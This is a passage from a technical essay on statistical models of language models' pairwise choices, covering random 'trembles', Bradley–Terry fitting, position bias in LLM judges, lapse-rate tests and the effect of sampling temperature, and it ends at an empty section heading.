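Halving the utility gaps moves close choices closer to 50/50, but an option that is good enough still wins nearly always. With trembling, the better option sometimes loses no matter how good it is. Beyond a gap of about 6, improving it further hardly raises its chance of being chosen, because nearly all its remaining losses come from random responses.

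Jerdee and Newman describe the difference geometrically. If one plots the choice probability against the utility gap, trembles squeeze the S-shaped curve vertically towards 50%. Weaker preferences stretch it horizontally. Their model has a parameter for each:

$$p = \frac{\alpha}{2} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}$$

where $\beta$, their depth of competition, is the sensitivity of the choice to the gap. *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2025) takes this approach to people's decisions to cooperate or defect, using the sensitivity for ordinary noise and the tremble for inattention and slips. When $\beta$ is zero, every choice is a toss-up. When it's very large, the chooser always picks the better option unless it trembles.

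Near a gap of zero, the slope of the curve is $(1-\alpha)\beta/4$, so only the product of $1-\alpha$ and $\beta$ matters there. That is why the two kinds of noise look similar in the first row of the table.

The two kinds of noise also lead to different choice rates on pairs the researcher hasn't asked about. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each with an original gap of 2, so that both win 73% of the time under either kind of noise. If the noise halves the gaps, the odds of A over C are still the product of the odds for the other two pairs, and A beats C 88% of the time. With trembles, A beats C only 79% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model without a tremble term would predict 88% in both cases.

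### The cost of leaving trembles out

Researchers usually fit a choice model by maximum likelihood, which means finding the scores that give the observed answers the highest probability. These scores also maximize the log-likelihood, the natural logarithm of that probability. An answer lowers the log-likelihood more when the model gives it a lower probability.

Suppose A is better than B by a gap of $\Delta = 8$, and the chooser picks B once. Under Bradley–Terry, that choice has a probability of 0.0335% and lowers the log-likelihood by 8. With a tremble rate of $\alpha = 0.2$, its probability is just over 10%, and it lowers the log-likelihood by 2.3. When the gap is large, a contrary choice lowers the log-likelihood by about $\Delta$ under Bradley–Terry, which has no upper limit, but by at most $-\ln(\alpha/2)$ under a tremble model.

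Such a large penalty pushes the plain Bradley–Terry model's fitted scores closer together. If the chooser names A nine times and B once, the plain model fits best with a gap of 2.2, for a log-likelihood of −3.25. The tremble model fits the ten answers equally well with a gap of 8. If the chooser really does tremble 20% of the time, the plain model misses most of the gap.

This shrinkage is proportionally greater for larger gaps. With unlimited answers, a tremble rate of 0.2 and each pair fitted separately, plain Bradley–Terry would turn a true gap of 1 into 0.78, a gap of 2 into 1.42 and a gap of 8 into 2.19. A preference eight times as strong as another would therefore appear less than three times as strong. When Bradley–Terry is fitted to a larger set of options, each option gets a single score based on all the pairs, so errors from lopsided pairs can spread to the others.

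Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function I*, show that a single wrong answer can greatly change the slope of a fitted curve. In their example, an observer tries to detect a visual stimulus at six levels of intensity, with 50 trials at each. Before the last trial, the fitted curve has a slope of 1.045. On that trial, at the highest intensity, the observer blinks and guesses wrong, so the score at that level falls from 100% to 98%. The slope drops to 0.560 if the fitted model rules out such lapses, but is 1.062 if it allows them.

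They chose that example to make the problem visible, so they also ran simulations with more typical designs and lapses that lowered the ceiling by up to 5 percentage points (a tremble rate of up to 10%). Fits that assumed no lapses underestimated the slope by up to 30%, and the bias was largest in designs that included easy trials. Collecting more data narrowed the confidence intervals without reducing the bias, so the intervals often no longer contained the true value. When the fit allowed for lapses, the estimates were essentially unbiased with 480 or more trials.

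Guessing a lapse rate in advance worked only if the guess was within about one percentage point of the truth. The fitted lapse rates were inaccurate, because lapses are rare and most look like ordinary responses. This didn't trouble Wichmann and Hill, who included the lapse rate only to protect the other estimates from bias. The inaccuracy matters more to someone who wants to know how often a language model answers at random.

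Where trembles are rare, leaving them out of the model makes its predictions only slightly worse. Jerdee and Newman hid a fifth of the results in each of their 15 data sets on games and hierarchies and predicted them from the rest. Their full model did best or tied for best every time, but a version with $\alpha$ fixed at zero came close in many cases, particularly for sports and games.

They also tried the opposite extreme, in which the better competitor always wins except when a coin flip decides the result. Every upset then counts equally against a ranking, so the best ranking is the one with the fewest upsets. This method was usually much worse than the full model at assigning probabilities to the hidden results, but comparable and sometimes better at picking the winner. It was again easier to predict who would win than how likely the win was.

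### When random answers favour the first option

So far the coin has been fair. A language model that answers without comparing the options may instead tend to name the one it reads first. Suppose its random responses go to the first option with probability $g$. The chance of picking A then depends on where A appears:

$$p_{\text{first}} = \alpha g + (1-\alpha)F, \qquad p_{\text{second}} = \alpha(1-g) + (1-\alpha)F$$

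Suppose the tremble rate is 0.5, the core probability of choosing A is 0.6, and a tremble picks the first option with probability $g = 0.9$. The model then chooses A $0.45+0.30 = 75\%$ of the time when A comes first and $0.05+0.30 = 35\%$ of the time when it comes second. A researcher who always put A second would conclude that the model prefers B.

Averaging the two orders gives 55%. That's exactly what a fair coin would have produced, because $g$ and $1-g$ add up to 1:

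$$\frac{p_{\text{first}}+p_{\text{second}}}{2} = \frac{\alpha}{2} + (1-\alpha)F$$

Counterbalancing therefore restores the original formula and its guarantee about direction for any $g$, but the two orders need equal weight. If A came second in 70% of the questions, the model would choose A only 47% of the time overall, and the majority choice would be wrong.

A researcher who knew the bias could identify the preference from one order. Komarova shows that unequal guessing moves the dividing line between the two preferences away from 50%. Here it moves to 70% when A comes first and to 30% when A comes second. The observed rates of 75% and 35% are each above the line for their order, so either one is enough to infer correctly that the model prefers A.

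The difference between the two orders also sets a lower bound on the tremble rate. The difference equals $\alpha(2g-1)$, which is 0.4 in this example. Since $g$ can't exceed 1, the tremble rate must be at least 0.4. The two percentages are compatible with tremble rates from 0.4 to 0.9 and core choice probabilities from 58% to 100%.

Counterbalancing works because swapping the options gives the advantage of position to the other one. If random responses favoured the longer description instead, the same option would have the advantage in both orders. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) considers language models that judge other models' answers and may have both kinds of bias. Comparisons between answers can reveal the preference for a position, but not how much of an answer's score comes from its quality and how much from its length.

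### When position shifts the logits

Position can also influence the comparison itself. In *DIAL* (2026), which again concerns language models as judges, a constant $b$ is added to the utility gap when A comes first and subtracted when it comes second. Writing $\sigma$ for the logistic function, the two choice probabilities are

$$p_{\text{first}} = \sigma(\Delta+b), \qquad p_{\text{second}} = \sigma(\Delta-b)$$

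The size of $b$ differs between models. For instance, *BayesJudge* (2026) finds almost no position bias in DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a strong bias towards the second answer in Claude Haiku 4.5.

Counterbalancing preserves direction here too. Because $1-\sigma(x) = \sigma(-x)$,

$$p_{\text{first}}+p_{\text{second}}-1 = \sigma(b+\Delta)-\sigma(b-\Delta)$$

The logistic function always increases, so the right-hand side is positive exactly when $\Delta$ is. The probability of choosing A, averaged over the two orders, is therefore above one half if and only if the model prefers A. Adding fair coin flips doesn't change this, by the same argument as before.

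Averaging the choice probabilities over both orders understates the strength of the preference. With a gap of 1 and a $b$ of 2, A wins 95% of the time when it comes first and 27% when it comes second. The average is 61%, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.45. To recover the true gap of 1, the researcher has to average the log-odds, here 3 and −1, instead of the probabilities. *Who can we trust?* (2026) likewise removes position bias from the judges' probabilities before fitting Bradley–Terry scores.

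With several options, we can estimate $b$ without showing any pair in both orders. Suppose A comes first against B, B first against C, and C first against A. The three utility gaps cancel, so the three log-odds add up to $3b$. But this assumes the model has consistent scores. A model that genuinely prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would produce the same pattern without position bias. Showing each pair in both orders distinguishes position bias from cyclic preferences.

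Of the two kinds of position bias, biased guessing changes the result for every pair by the same amount, 40 percentage points in the example above, however lopsided the preference, whereas a shift in the logits matters most in close choices. With a $b$ of 2, swapping the order changes the result by 76 points when the options are equally good and by less than 2 points when the gap is 6. GPT-4o's tendency to answer "A" when money and a car were close in value, but not otherwise, looks more like a shift in the logits.

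A researcher who only wants the direction doesn't need to know which kind of bias is present. The average of the probabilities is above one half when $p_{\text{first}}+p_{\text{second}} > 1$. The average of the log-odds is positive when

$$p_{\text{first}}\,p_{\text{second}} > (1-p_{\text{first}})(1-p_{\text{second}})$$

and multiplying out the right-hand side reduces this to the same condition. The two methods can disagree about how strongly the model prefers A, but never about whether it does.

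## Can random responding be told apart from weak preference?

A single pair of options can't settle the question, however often a researcher asks about it. Take again the language model that picks the parrot over the kayak 60% of the time. Its answers fit a weak preference with no trembles, a certain preference with a tremble rate of 0.8, and everything in between:

| Tremble rate $\alpha$ | Core choice probability $F$ | Utility gap $\Delta$ |
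|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 0.4 | 67% | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 75% | 1.10 |
| 0.8 | 100% | infinite |

Every row predicts exactly 60%. Collecting more answers would help the researcher distinguish a rate of 60% from one of 58%, but it wouldn't help them determine which row is right. Statisticians call this a failure of identification, meaning that different parameter values imply the same probabilities for everything the researcher can observe.

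Repeating the same question sets an upper limit on the tremble rate $\alpha$. Because of trembles, each option gets at least $\alpha/2$ of the choices on average, so $\alpha$ can't be more than twice the losing option's share. Here that limit is 0.8. To narrow the range further, the researcher has to ask about other pairs.

### Easy questions

When one option is much better, almost all its losses come from coin flips, so its choice probability is close to the ceiling of $1-\alpha/2$, where the tremble rate $\alpha$ is the share of choices made by coin flip. Suppose the researcher offers the model a sound kayak or the same kayak with a hole in it, and the model picks the damaged one 5 times in 100. That suggests a tremble rate of about 0.1. If the model also picks a parrot over another option 60% of the time, the parrot's core choice probability, which excludes coin flips, is about 61%, a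 weak preference. If the model had picked the damaged kayak 38 times, the tremble rate would be about 0.76 and the parrot's core probability about 92%, a strong preference.

This inference assumes that the gap between the two kayaks is very large. With a gap of 3, a Bradley–Terry chooser who never trembles would still pick the damaged one 4.7% of the time. The researcher can check this assumption by making the damaged kayak even worse. If the error rate stops falling, the remaining errors are probably trembles.

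The inference also assumes that the model trembles as often on hard questions as on easy ones. If it picks at random mainly in difficult ethical dilemmas, a tremble rate estimated from an easy question about kayaks will be too low for those dilemmas.

### Several pairs with shared scores

Comparing each option with several others provides a second source of information. With $n$ options, there are $n$ unknowns to estimate, made up of $n-1$ independent utility gaps and one tremble rate. Each of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs gives one choice probability. Two options give one probability for two unknowns, and three options give three probabilities for three unknowns. Four options give six probabilities for four unknowns, which leaves two extra to test whether the model fits.

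For three options, the Bradley–Terry model with trembles has an exact solution. Let $q$ be an option's lead, meaning its choice probability minus one half. If A beats B and B beats C, then

$$(1-\alpha)^2 = \frac{4\,q_{AB}\,q_{BC}\,q_{AC}}{q_{AB}+q_{BC}-q_{AC}}$$

If A beats B and B beats C 73% of the time each, then A beating C 88% of the time implies almost no trembling, while 79% implies a tremble rate of about 0.4. These figures come from writing each option's lead over 50% as $\tfrac{1-\alpha}{2}\tanh(\Delta/2)$, where $\alpha$ is the tremble rate and $\Delta$ is the difference in utility, and applying the addition formula for tanh.

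The method works badly when all the choices are close. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time, and B beats C 55% of the time. A should then beat C 59.9% of the time if there are no trembles, and 59.6% of the time if the tremble rate is 0.5. A researcher would need more than 100,000 answers to detect the difference, because when the gaps between options are near zero, adding trembles has almost the same effect as making the gaps smaller. If B and C are exactly tied, the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

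The solution also depends on assuming a logistic curve. A curve based on the Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails, gives the worse option about 5% of the choices at a gap of 6, compared with 0.2% for the logistic. If the model's core choices followed such a curve, a researcher who assumed the logistic would mistake some of them for trembles.

### From counts to estimates

Consider a simulated chooser whose true parameters are known. It trembles 20% of the time, and its utility gaps are 1 between the parrot and the kayak and 2 between the kayak and an umbrella. It answers 200 questions about each pair, half in each order, and gives these counts:

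- parrot over kayak: 140 to 60
- kayak over umbrella: 158 to 42
- parrot over umbrella: 174 to 26

If the chooser picks $i$ over $j$ on $n_{ij}$ occasions, the log-likelihood is

$$\ln L = \sum_{i<j}\Big[n_{ij}\ln p_{ij} + n_{ji}\ln(1-p_{ij})\Big],\qquad p_{ij} = \frac{\alpha}{2}+\frac{1-\alpha}{1+e^{-(u_i-u_j)}}$$

With three options, the exact solution maximizes the likelihood. The three choice rates exceed 0.5 by 0.20, 0.29 and 0.37, so $(1-\alpha)^2$ is 0.715 and the estimated tremble rate is 0.15.

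With more options there is no such shortcut, and the researcher needs a search procedure. Expectation–maximisation is a common one. It treats the coin flip behind each answer as missing data and alternates between guessing the flips and updating the parameters:

1. Start with a guess, such as a tremble rate of 0.3 and the gaps 1 and 2.
2. For each answer, calculate the probability that it was a coin flip. If the chosen option has a core choice probability of $F$, this is
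$$r = \frac{\alpha/2}{\alpha/2+(1-\alpha)F}$$
Under the starting guess, an answer of "parrot" against the umbrella was a coin flip with probability 0.18, and an answer of "umbrella" with probability 0.82.
3. Take the average of $r$ over all 600 answers as the new tremble rate, which is 0.28. Then refit the Bradley–Terry scores, giving each answer a weight of $1-r$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

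No round can lower the likelihood. Here the tremble rate gradually falls to 0.15. At that point the procedure attributes about 15 of the 174 parrot answers and about 15 of the 26 umbrella answers to coin flips, without labeling any particular answer as a tremble. The two counts are equal because the coin is fair.

Statisticians call this kind of model a finite mixture. Bland, Conte and Moffatt, in *Experimental Data and Econometrics*, trace the problem of separating a mixture's components back to Karl Pearson in 1894. Experimental economists mostly use mixtures to classify people into hidden types, but the tremble model is used to classify individual answers.

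The estimate of 0.15 is close to the true 0.2, but its standard error is 0.13. If the parrot had won four more of its 200 contests with the umbrella, the estimate would have been 0.05, and with eight more wins it would have been zero. With four fewer wins, it would have been 0.24.

An easy question does much more for precision. Suppose the chooser also answers 200 questions about the two kayaks and picks the damaged one 19 times. If the gap between them is so large that only trembles can explain those choices, the estimates improve as follows:

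| | True value | Plain Bradley–Terry, three pairs | Tremble model, three pairs | Tremble model with the easy pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tremble rate | 0.20 | fixed at 0 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Standard error of the tremble rate | | | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Gap, parrot and kayak | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Gap, kayak and umbrella | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

If the gap between the two kayaks were really 4, some of the 19 choices would be ordinary errors, and the easy pair alone would imply a tremble rate of 0.16 instead of 0.19.

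A researcher who only wants the preferences can skip estimating trembles and fit the model with a loss function that limits the influence of surprising answers. Guo, Roelofs and Figner (2025) recommend this in *Improving Parameter Recovery in Computational Models* when fitting each person separately. It worked well in their tests on learning tasks and on choices between earlier and later rewards, with varying numbers of outliers.

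### Prior beliefs about the tremble rate

A Bayesian analysis multiplies the likelihood by a prior distribution, which gives the plausibility of each tremble rate before the data come in. When data are sparse, a prior that favours low tremble rates keeps a few odd answers from making the estimate extreme.

A Bayesian analysis can't separate random responding from weak preference using a single pair of options. Suppose a researcher knows that a model chooses one option exactly 60% of the time, and began by treating all tremble rates and all core choice probabilities (those without trembling) as equally likely. Tremble rates above 0.8 are then impossible, a rate of 0.75 is four times as plausible as zero, and the average estimate is about 0.5. The higher plausibility of 0.75 comes from the prior. A high tremble rate confines the observed choice probability to a narrow band around 50%, so each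 value in the band, including 60%, is more likely than it would be if the probability could fall anywhere. A researcher who began by expecting strong preferences would infer even more trembling from the same answers.

### Testing for any trembles at all

A simpler question is whether the chooser trembles at all. The usual test for an extra parameter fits the model with and without it and doubles the difference in log-likelihood. If the parameter's true value is zero, this statistic exceeds 3.84 5% of the time.

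The 5% threshold of 3.84 is too high for trembles because a tremble rate can't be negative. If the true rate is zero, the best-fitting value would fall below zero, if allowed, in about half of all large samples. In those samples the estimate stops at zero and the test statistic is zero too. In the other half, the statistic follows its usual distribution. The correct 5% threshold is therefore 2.71, and a researcher who uses 3.84 will miss more real trembles than necessary.

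Moffatt and Peters studied how three standard tests perform on this problem. The likelihood-ratio test is the one just described. The Wald test compares the estimated tremble rate with its standard error. The Lagrange multiplier test needs only the model without trembles, and checks whether the likelihood would rise if the tremble rate moved slightly above zero. Each answer contributes

$$\frac{1}{2F}-1$$

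to that slope, where $F$ is the probability that the plain model gave to the answer. An answer with a probability of 99% contributes about −0.5, and one with a probability of 1% contributes 49. The evidence for trembling therefore comes mostly from a few answers that the plain model considers nearly impossible.

Moffatt and Peters also extended the method to panel data, in which each person answers many questions, and applied it to a well-known economic experiment. One person's answers all reflect the same tastes, so a test that treats them as coming from unrelated people can give wrong results. The same problem can arise when a researcher pools answers from several language models.

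The simulated chooser trembles a fifth of the time, but the likelihood-ratio statistic for its 600 answers on the three original pairs is only 0.75, which is not significant evidence of trembles. Unless some of the pairs are lopsided, a result like this is weak evidence about whether the chooser trembles.

### Estimating errors by reversing the order

Li (2025), in *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, measures unreliability without an easy pair or a list of correct answers. Li asked language models which of two texts, such as short poems, was better, and presented each pair in both orders. Li assumes that one text in each pair really is better and that each answer is wrong with the same probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others. A model then picks different texts in the two orders for a share $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ of the pairs.

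To estimate $\varepsilon$, Li gave each text a point for every text it beat in both orders and subtracted one for every text it lost to in both. Contradictory pairs counted as zero. With 100 texts and no errors, the scores would be 99, 97, 95 and so on down to −99. Errors make the scores depart from this sequence. Li simulated the scores for error rates from 0 to 50% and chose the rate that best matched the real scores. For ChatGPT (GPT-4.1 mini) and 100 short poems, that rate was 13%, equivalent to a tremble rate of 26%.

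Li's other figures cast doubt on that interpretation. ChatGPT contradicted itself on 39% of the pairs, but independent errors at a rate of 13% would produce contradictions on only 23%. A 39% contradiction rate would require an error rate of about 27%, so a single constant error rate can't account for both the ranking and the contradictions. One likely reason is that the contradictions were concentrated among poems of similar quality, where they disturb the ranking less. Weak preferences combined with position bias would produce this pattern.

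The share of contradictions also varied less between runs than random responding would produce. In three complete runs, it was 39.01%, 38.95% and 39.03%. If every pair had the same 39% chance of a contradiction each time, the share would typically vary by about 0.7 percentage points from run to run. This suggests that mostly the same pairs were contradictory each time. Li used a temperature of 0.1, which leaves little randomness in the answers, so much of the estimated error is probably a consistent response to the order of the texts.

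Li let the error rate depend on position and estimated ChatGPT's at 15.5% when the better poem was first and 10% when it was second. One comparison in each order can't separate these rates, because swapping them leaves the probability of every outcome unchanged. Li therefore repeated the comparisons up to three times in each order.

Across six models, the estimates were mostly below 20% for slogans, poems and scientific abstracts, and between 20% and 50% for paragraphs of random or invented words. Li attributes the higher rates to neither text being clearly better. But if neither text is better, choosing either one is not an error, and the estimate measures something closer to indifference.

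The estimates also depended on the wording of the instructions. Li tried leaving out the type of text, translating the prompt into Chinese and removing the system prompt, which holds the model's general instructions. Each change altered the error rates by more than a third on average. Across the three changes, Qwen's error rates rose by an average of 66% and Claude's by 2.5%.

Li also fitted a Bradley–Terry model with a constant position term and found that its estimates were often at the ends of the permitted range. Li concludes that the ranking method gives more coherent error rates. But the position term shifts the utility gap and isn't a probability of error, so there was little reason to expect the two methods' numbers to agree.

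### Sensitivity, beliefs and utilities

When options have uncertain outcomes, a choice also depends on how likely the chooser thinks each outcome is. Subjective expected utility is expected utility calculated with the chooser's own estimates of the probabilities. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, investigates which parts of this process a researcher can recover from noisy choices. In Helzner's model, the log-odds of choosing one option over another are

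$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \beta\,(\eta_A-\eta_B)$$

where $\eta$ is an option's expected utility and $\beta$ is the chooser's sensitivity to it.

Helzner proves that the choice probabilities determine the sensitivity parameter $\beta$ if the expected utilities are known and at least one question offers options of different value. If the expected utilities are unknown, the data determine only the product of $\beta$ and the utility gap, so doubling $\beta$ and halving all the utilities would leave the choice probabilities unchanged. Helzner removes this ambiguity by setting the utility of the worst outcome to 0 and that of the best to 1.

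Beliefs and utilities are harder to separate because they are multiplied together. Suppose an option leads either to the worst outcome or to a moderately good one. A chooser who gives the good outcome a utility of 0.8 and a 50% chance assigns the option an expected utility of 0.4, and so does a chooser who gives that outcome a utility of 0.5 and an 80% chance.

Helzner tested this on simulated choosers. Sensitivity was estimated well, with 90% intervals that contained the true value in 45 of 50 simulated data sets, but the intervals for beliefs and utilities stayed wide. Helzner then added lotteries with stated probabilities, where the chooser's beliefs play no part. These lotteries identify the utilities in principle if they are varied enough, but replacing 25 of 50 uncertain choices with lotteries narrowed the intervals for utilities by only 0.8%. Doubling the number of uncertain choices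 from 25 to 50 reduced the error in the estimated sensitivity by 27%.

Identification guarantees the right answer only with unlimited data, so 50 choices may reveal almost nothing about it. Some designs can't identify beliefs even with unlimited data. When Helzner applied the method to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at several sampling temperatures, the statistical model had at least 64 free parameters for beliefs, but the options allowed only 29 independent comparisons of expected utility.

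Helzner's model has no tremble term, so if a language model answered some questions at random, the analysis would generally produce a lower sensitivity estimate, and a reader could mistake random responding for a weak response to expected utility.

### Choosers who almost never vary

Consistent answers make the direction of a preference obvious but leave little noise to measure. As Helzner points out, if a chooser picks the best option every time, the likelihood keeps rising as $\beta$ increases, so no finite value of $\beta$ maximizes it. Adding a prior gives a finite estimate, but one that depends heavily on the prior.

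Suppose a language model picks the parrot over the kayak 100 times out of 100. A tremble model then fits best with a tremble rate of zero and an infinite utility gap. Tremble rates above about 6% are implausible, but a gap of 10 fits almost as well as a gap of 100. If the language model picks the kayak once in the 100 choices, a gap of 4.6 with no trembles fits exactly as well as a certain preference for the parrot with a tremble rate of 2%.

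If a model always chooses the parrot over the kayak, the researcher needs harder questions to measure the strength of that preference, for instance by adding money to the kayak until the model's choices start to vary. If the model instead switches abruptly to always choosing the kayak, there is still no noise from which to estimate a scale. The switching point then shows how much money makes up the difference, without any estimate of choice probabilities.

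At the other extreme, a chooser with a sensitivity of zero responds at random to everything. Its beliefs and utilities don't affect its choices, so no data can reveal them.

### When the more cautious chooser takes more risks

Even a correct description of the noise can give strange results when the researcher combines it with a standard utility function. A common choice is constant relative risk aversion, in which the utility of an amount $x$ is

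$$u(x) = \frac{x^{1-\rho}}{1-\rho}$$

and a higher $\rho$ means more caution. One would expect a chooser with a higher $\rho$ to take the safe option more often. Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastically more risk averse*, shows that the usual models, which add Fechner error to utility gaps, don't guarantee this.

Sung and Wincelberg (2026), in *Risk Aversion Reversals*, give an example with two people. Anne is more risk-averse than Bob, with a $\rho$ of 0.8 to his 0.3, and her choices are less noisy, with a noise variance of 0.5 to his 1. Both choose between a safe $8 and a 50–50 chance of $4 or $12. Anne takes the safe option 60% of the time and Bob 57%, as expected. If all the amounts triple, Bob takes the safe option more often than Anne, 65% of the time to her 62%, even though he is less risk-averse.

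The reversal comes from the scale of the utilities. Tripling the stakes multiplies every utility gap by $3^{1-\rho}$, which is 1.25 for Anne and 2.16 for Bob, while the noise stays the same. Bob's preference for the safe option therefore grows much more than Anne's relative to the noise.

A researcher who saw only the larger stakes might conclude that Bob is the more cautious of the two. Likewise, an apparent difference in risk aversion between two language models might depend on whether the questions involved tens of dollars or thousands.

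Giving each chooser a separate noise level doesn't solve the problem. Sung and Wincelberg prove that reversals occur with this utility function for some pairs of gambles, whatever the noise level or the shape of the Fechner curve. This holds even if the noise varies smoothly between questions. Wilcox had proposed dividing each utility gap by the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes in the question. This works when the gambles share three possible outcomes but can fail when there are more. Sung and Wincelberg recommend changing the utility function instead, for example to a weighted sum of two standard ones, with the weights expressing the chooser's caution.

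Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, argue that some reversals are reasonable. Suppose two gambles have the same worst outcome, but one has slightly riskier good outcomes. An extremely cautious person, who looks almost only at the worst outcome, will be nearly indifferent between them. A moderately cautious person also cares about the good outcomes, so they prefer the safer gamble more clearly. On this view, the pair is a poor test of risk aversion, and the more cautious person's 50–50 answers correctly indicate a weak preference.

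This defence doesn't cover Anne and Bob, who choose between a gamble and a sure sum. Keffert and Schweizer agree that the standard model is flawed there. They also found that assuming the same noise level for everyone in an earlier experiment compressed the estimates of risk aversion into a narrow range. When they used a separate noise level for each person, the estimates mostly agreed with those from other models.

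### What a 50–50 split can mean

An even split is the most ambiguous result, because the chooser may be indifferent, may be choosing at random despite a strong preference, or may have strong reasons on both sides. Flanigan and Si (2026) call the last case conflict in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. In their examples, a person can save only one of two things from a runaway trolley. Someone choosing between an old sandwich and a plastic bag has hardly any reason to prefer either, while someone choosing between their mother and 1,000 strangers has powerful reasons for both.

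In Flanigan and Si's model, a person has several priorities, such as saving the most lives and protecting family. The model adds up the weighted reasons for each option separately. The person is indifferent if both totals are small, and in conflict if both are large and neither clearly outweighs the other. A Bradley–Terry model keeps only the difference between the totals, so two totals of 0.1 and two totals of 5 both give a utility gap of zero.

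The chooser's preference may also change from one occasion to the next. True-and-error theory separates such changes from random error in people's choices. *TEMAP2.R* (Birnbaum and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2018) provides software to fit the theory.

Changing the options can help distinguish weak preference from random responding. If a model chooses a parrot and a kayak equally often, the researcher can add $1,000 to the kayak. A nearly indifferent model should then choose the kayak almost every time, while a model that answers this question at random will still choose it half the time. A model with strong reasons on both sides may also barely change its choices, because $1,000 is small compared with those reasons. The test is therefore better at detecting indifference than at separating conflict from random choice.

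The researcher can also add a third answer, "indifferent". A model that answers entirely at random would pick each of the three answers about a third of the time. An indifferent model that trembles 20% of the time should pick "indifferent" 87% of the time. In a forced choice, both models would split 50–50. However, a model with a preference may also pick "indifferent" to avoid taking sides.

Recording contradictory answers as indifference can hide random responding. Karnysheva, Drescher and Klakow (2025), in *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs*, let a language model answer that it is indifferent, so that an assistant in a car would not have to rank a raincoat above an umbrella when the user likes both equally. They ask about each pair in both orders. If the model picks the raincoat in one order and the umbrella in the other, they record the two as equally preferred, just as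 if the model had answered "indifferent". This is practical for an assistant that has to act on the result, but a researcher studying noise should record contradictions separately from "indifferent" answers, because position bias or random choice can also produce a contradiction.

Conflict also needs its own answer option, since "indifferent" doesn't describe a choice between one's mother and 1,000 strangers. Flanigan and Si examined transcripts in which 20 people talked through decisions about who should receive a kidney, and found signs of indecision, such as hedging or going back and forth, in 18 of them. They then used simulations to test how well a computer could learn a person's priorities from forced choices when the person settled undecided cases at random, by a fixed bias or by a single overriding priority. Accuracy fell substantially on some measures and modestly on others.

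Letting the simulated people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed, even when the report did not distinguish conflict from indifference. A report of indecision shows that the options are closely balanced, which a single forced answer can't show. In most of these simulations, though, the computer started with the correct threshold for how balanced the reasons had to be before a person would report indecision. With a language model, the researcher would have to estimate that threshold too.

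## Does sampling temperature hide or change the preferred option?

Part of the noise in a language model's answers comes from the sampling temperature, $\tau$, which researchers can often control. The software divides the logits by $\tau$ before sampling. If the answer is a single token, temperature affects how often the model chooses its preferred option but not which option it chooses most often. If the model reasons before answering, or can word the same answer in several ways, changing the temperature can also change which option it chooses most often.

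### Sampling a token as a random utility choice

Buchanan and Foster's proof that sampling a token is equivalent to a random utility model also shows what temperature does: it scales the random shocks. The token with the highest total wins, and the total for token $i$ is

$$U_i = \ell_i + \tau\varepsilon_i$$

where $\ell_i$ is its logit. The shocks $\varepsilon_i$ are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of a shock below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-x})$. The proof has three steps:

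1. Take the shock to token $i$ as given. Token $i$ beats token $j$ if $\varepsilon_j < \varepsilon_i + (\ell_i-\ell_j)/\tau$, which has probability $\exp\!\big(-e^{-\varepsilon_i}\,e^{(\ell_j-\ell_i)/\tau}\big)$.
2. Because the shocks are independent, the probability that token $i$ beats every other token is the product of these terms. Multiply it by the density of $\varepsilon_i$, which is $e^{-\varepsilon_i}\exp(-e^{-\varepsilon_i})$. The result is $e^{-\varepsilon_i}\exp(-e^{-\varepsilon_i}S)$, where $S=\sum_j e^{(\ell_j-\ell_i)/\tau}$ runs over all tokens, including $i$.
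3. Integrate over all possible values of $\varepsilon_i$. Substituting $t=e^{-\varepsilon_i}$ turns the integral into $\int_0^\infty e^{-St}\,dt = 1/S$.

Written out, this is the softmax formula:

$$P(i) = \frac{1}{S} = \frac{e^{\ell_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\tau}}$$

When a language model answers in one token, the researcher knows the distribution of the shocks because the sampling software creates it, whereas an economist studying people has to assume one.

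### What temperature leaves unchanged

For two labels, A and B, the formula reduces to

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{\ell_A-\ell_B}{\tau}$$

Dividing a number by a positive temperature never changes its sign, so the label with the higher logit is more likely at every temperature above zero. With more than two labels, the whole ranking stays the same for the same reason. What changes is the size of the lead, as this table shows for a weak and a strong preference:

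| Temperature | Logit gap of 0.41 | Logit gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 98% | almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 99.8% |
| 1 | 60% | 95% |
| 2 | 55% | 82% |

A researcher who knows the temperature can undo its effect by multiplying the observed log-odds by $\tau$. Without knowing the temperature, the researcher can't tell a gap of 0.41 at a temperature of 0.5 from a gap of 0.82 at a temperature of 1.

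Some comparisons don't require the temperature at all. In Buchanan and Foster's investment questions, the utility of an asset is its expected return $\mu$ minus a penalty $\lambda R$, where $R$ is the expected squared return and $\lambda$ measures risk aversion. If each unit of utility adds $\kappa$ to the logit, the log-odds of choosing A are

$$\frac{\kappa}{\tau}\,\Delta\mu - \frac{\kappa\lambda}{\tau}\,\Delta R$$

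The researcher estimates the two coefficients and divides the second by the first. Both contain $\kappa/\tau$, which cancels, leaving $\lambda$.

In Buchanan and Foster's example of two portfolios, Option B's expected return is 7 percentage points higher than Option A's, and its $R$ is 419 higher. With $\kappa=0.4$ and $\lambda=0.005$, the model picks Option B 88% of the time at temperature 1 and 73% of the time at temperature 2. At both temperatures, one extra percentage point of return offsets 200 extra units of $R$.

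Asking the same questions at several temperatures therefore reveals nothing further about these preferences. Buchanan and Foster suggest doing it only to check their account. If it is right, the estimate of $\lambda$ should stay the same as the temperature $\tau$ rises, while the coefficients shrink in proportion to $1/\tau$.

### What very low and very high temperatures hide

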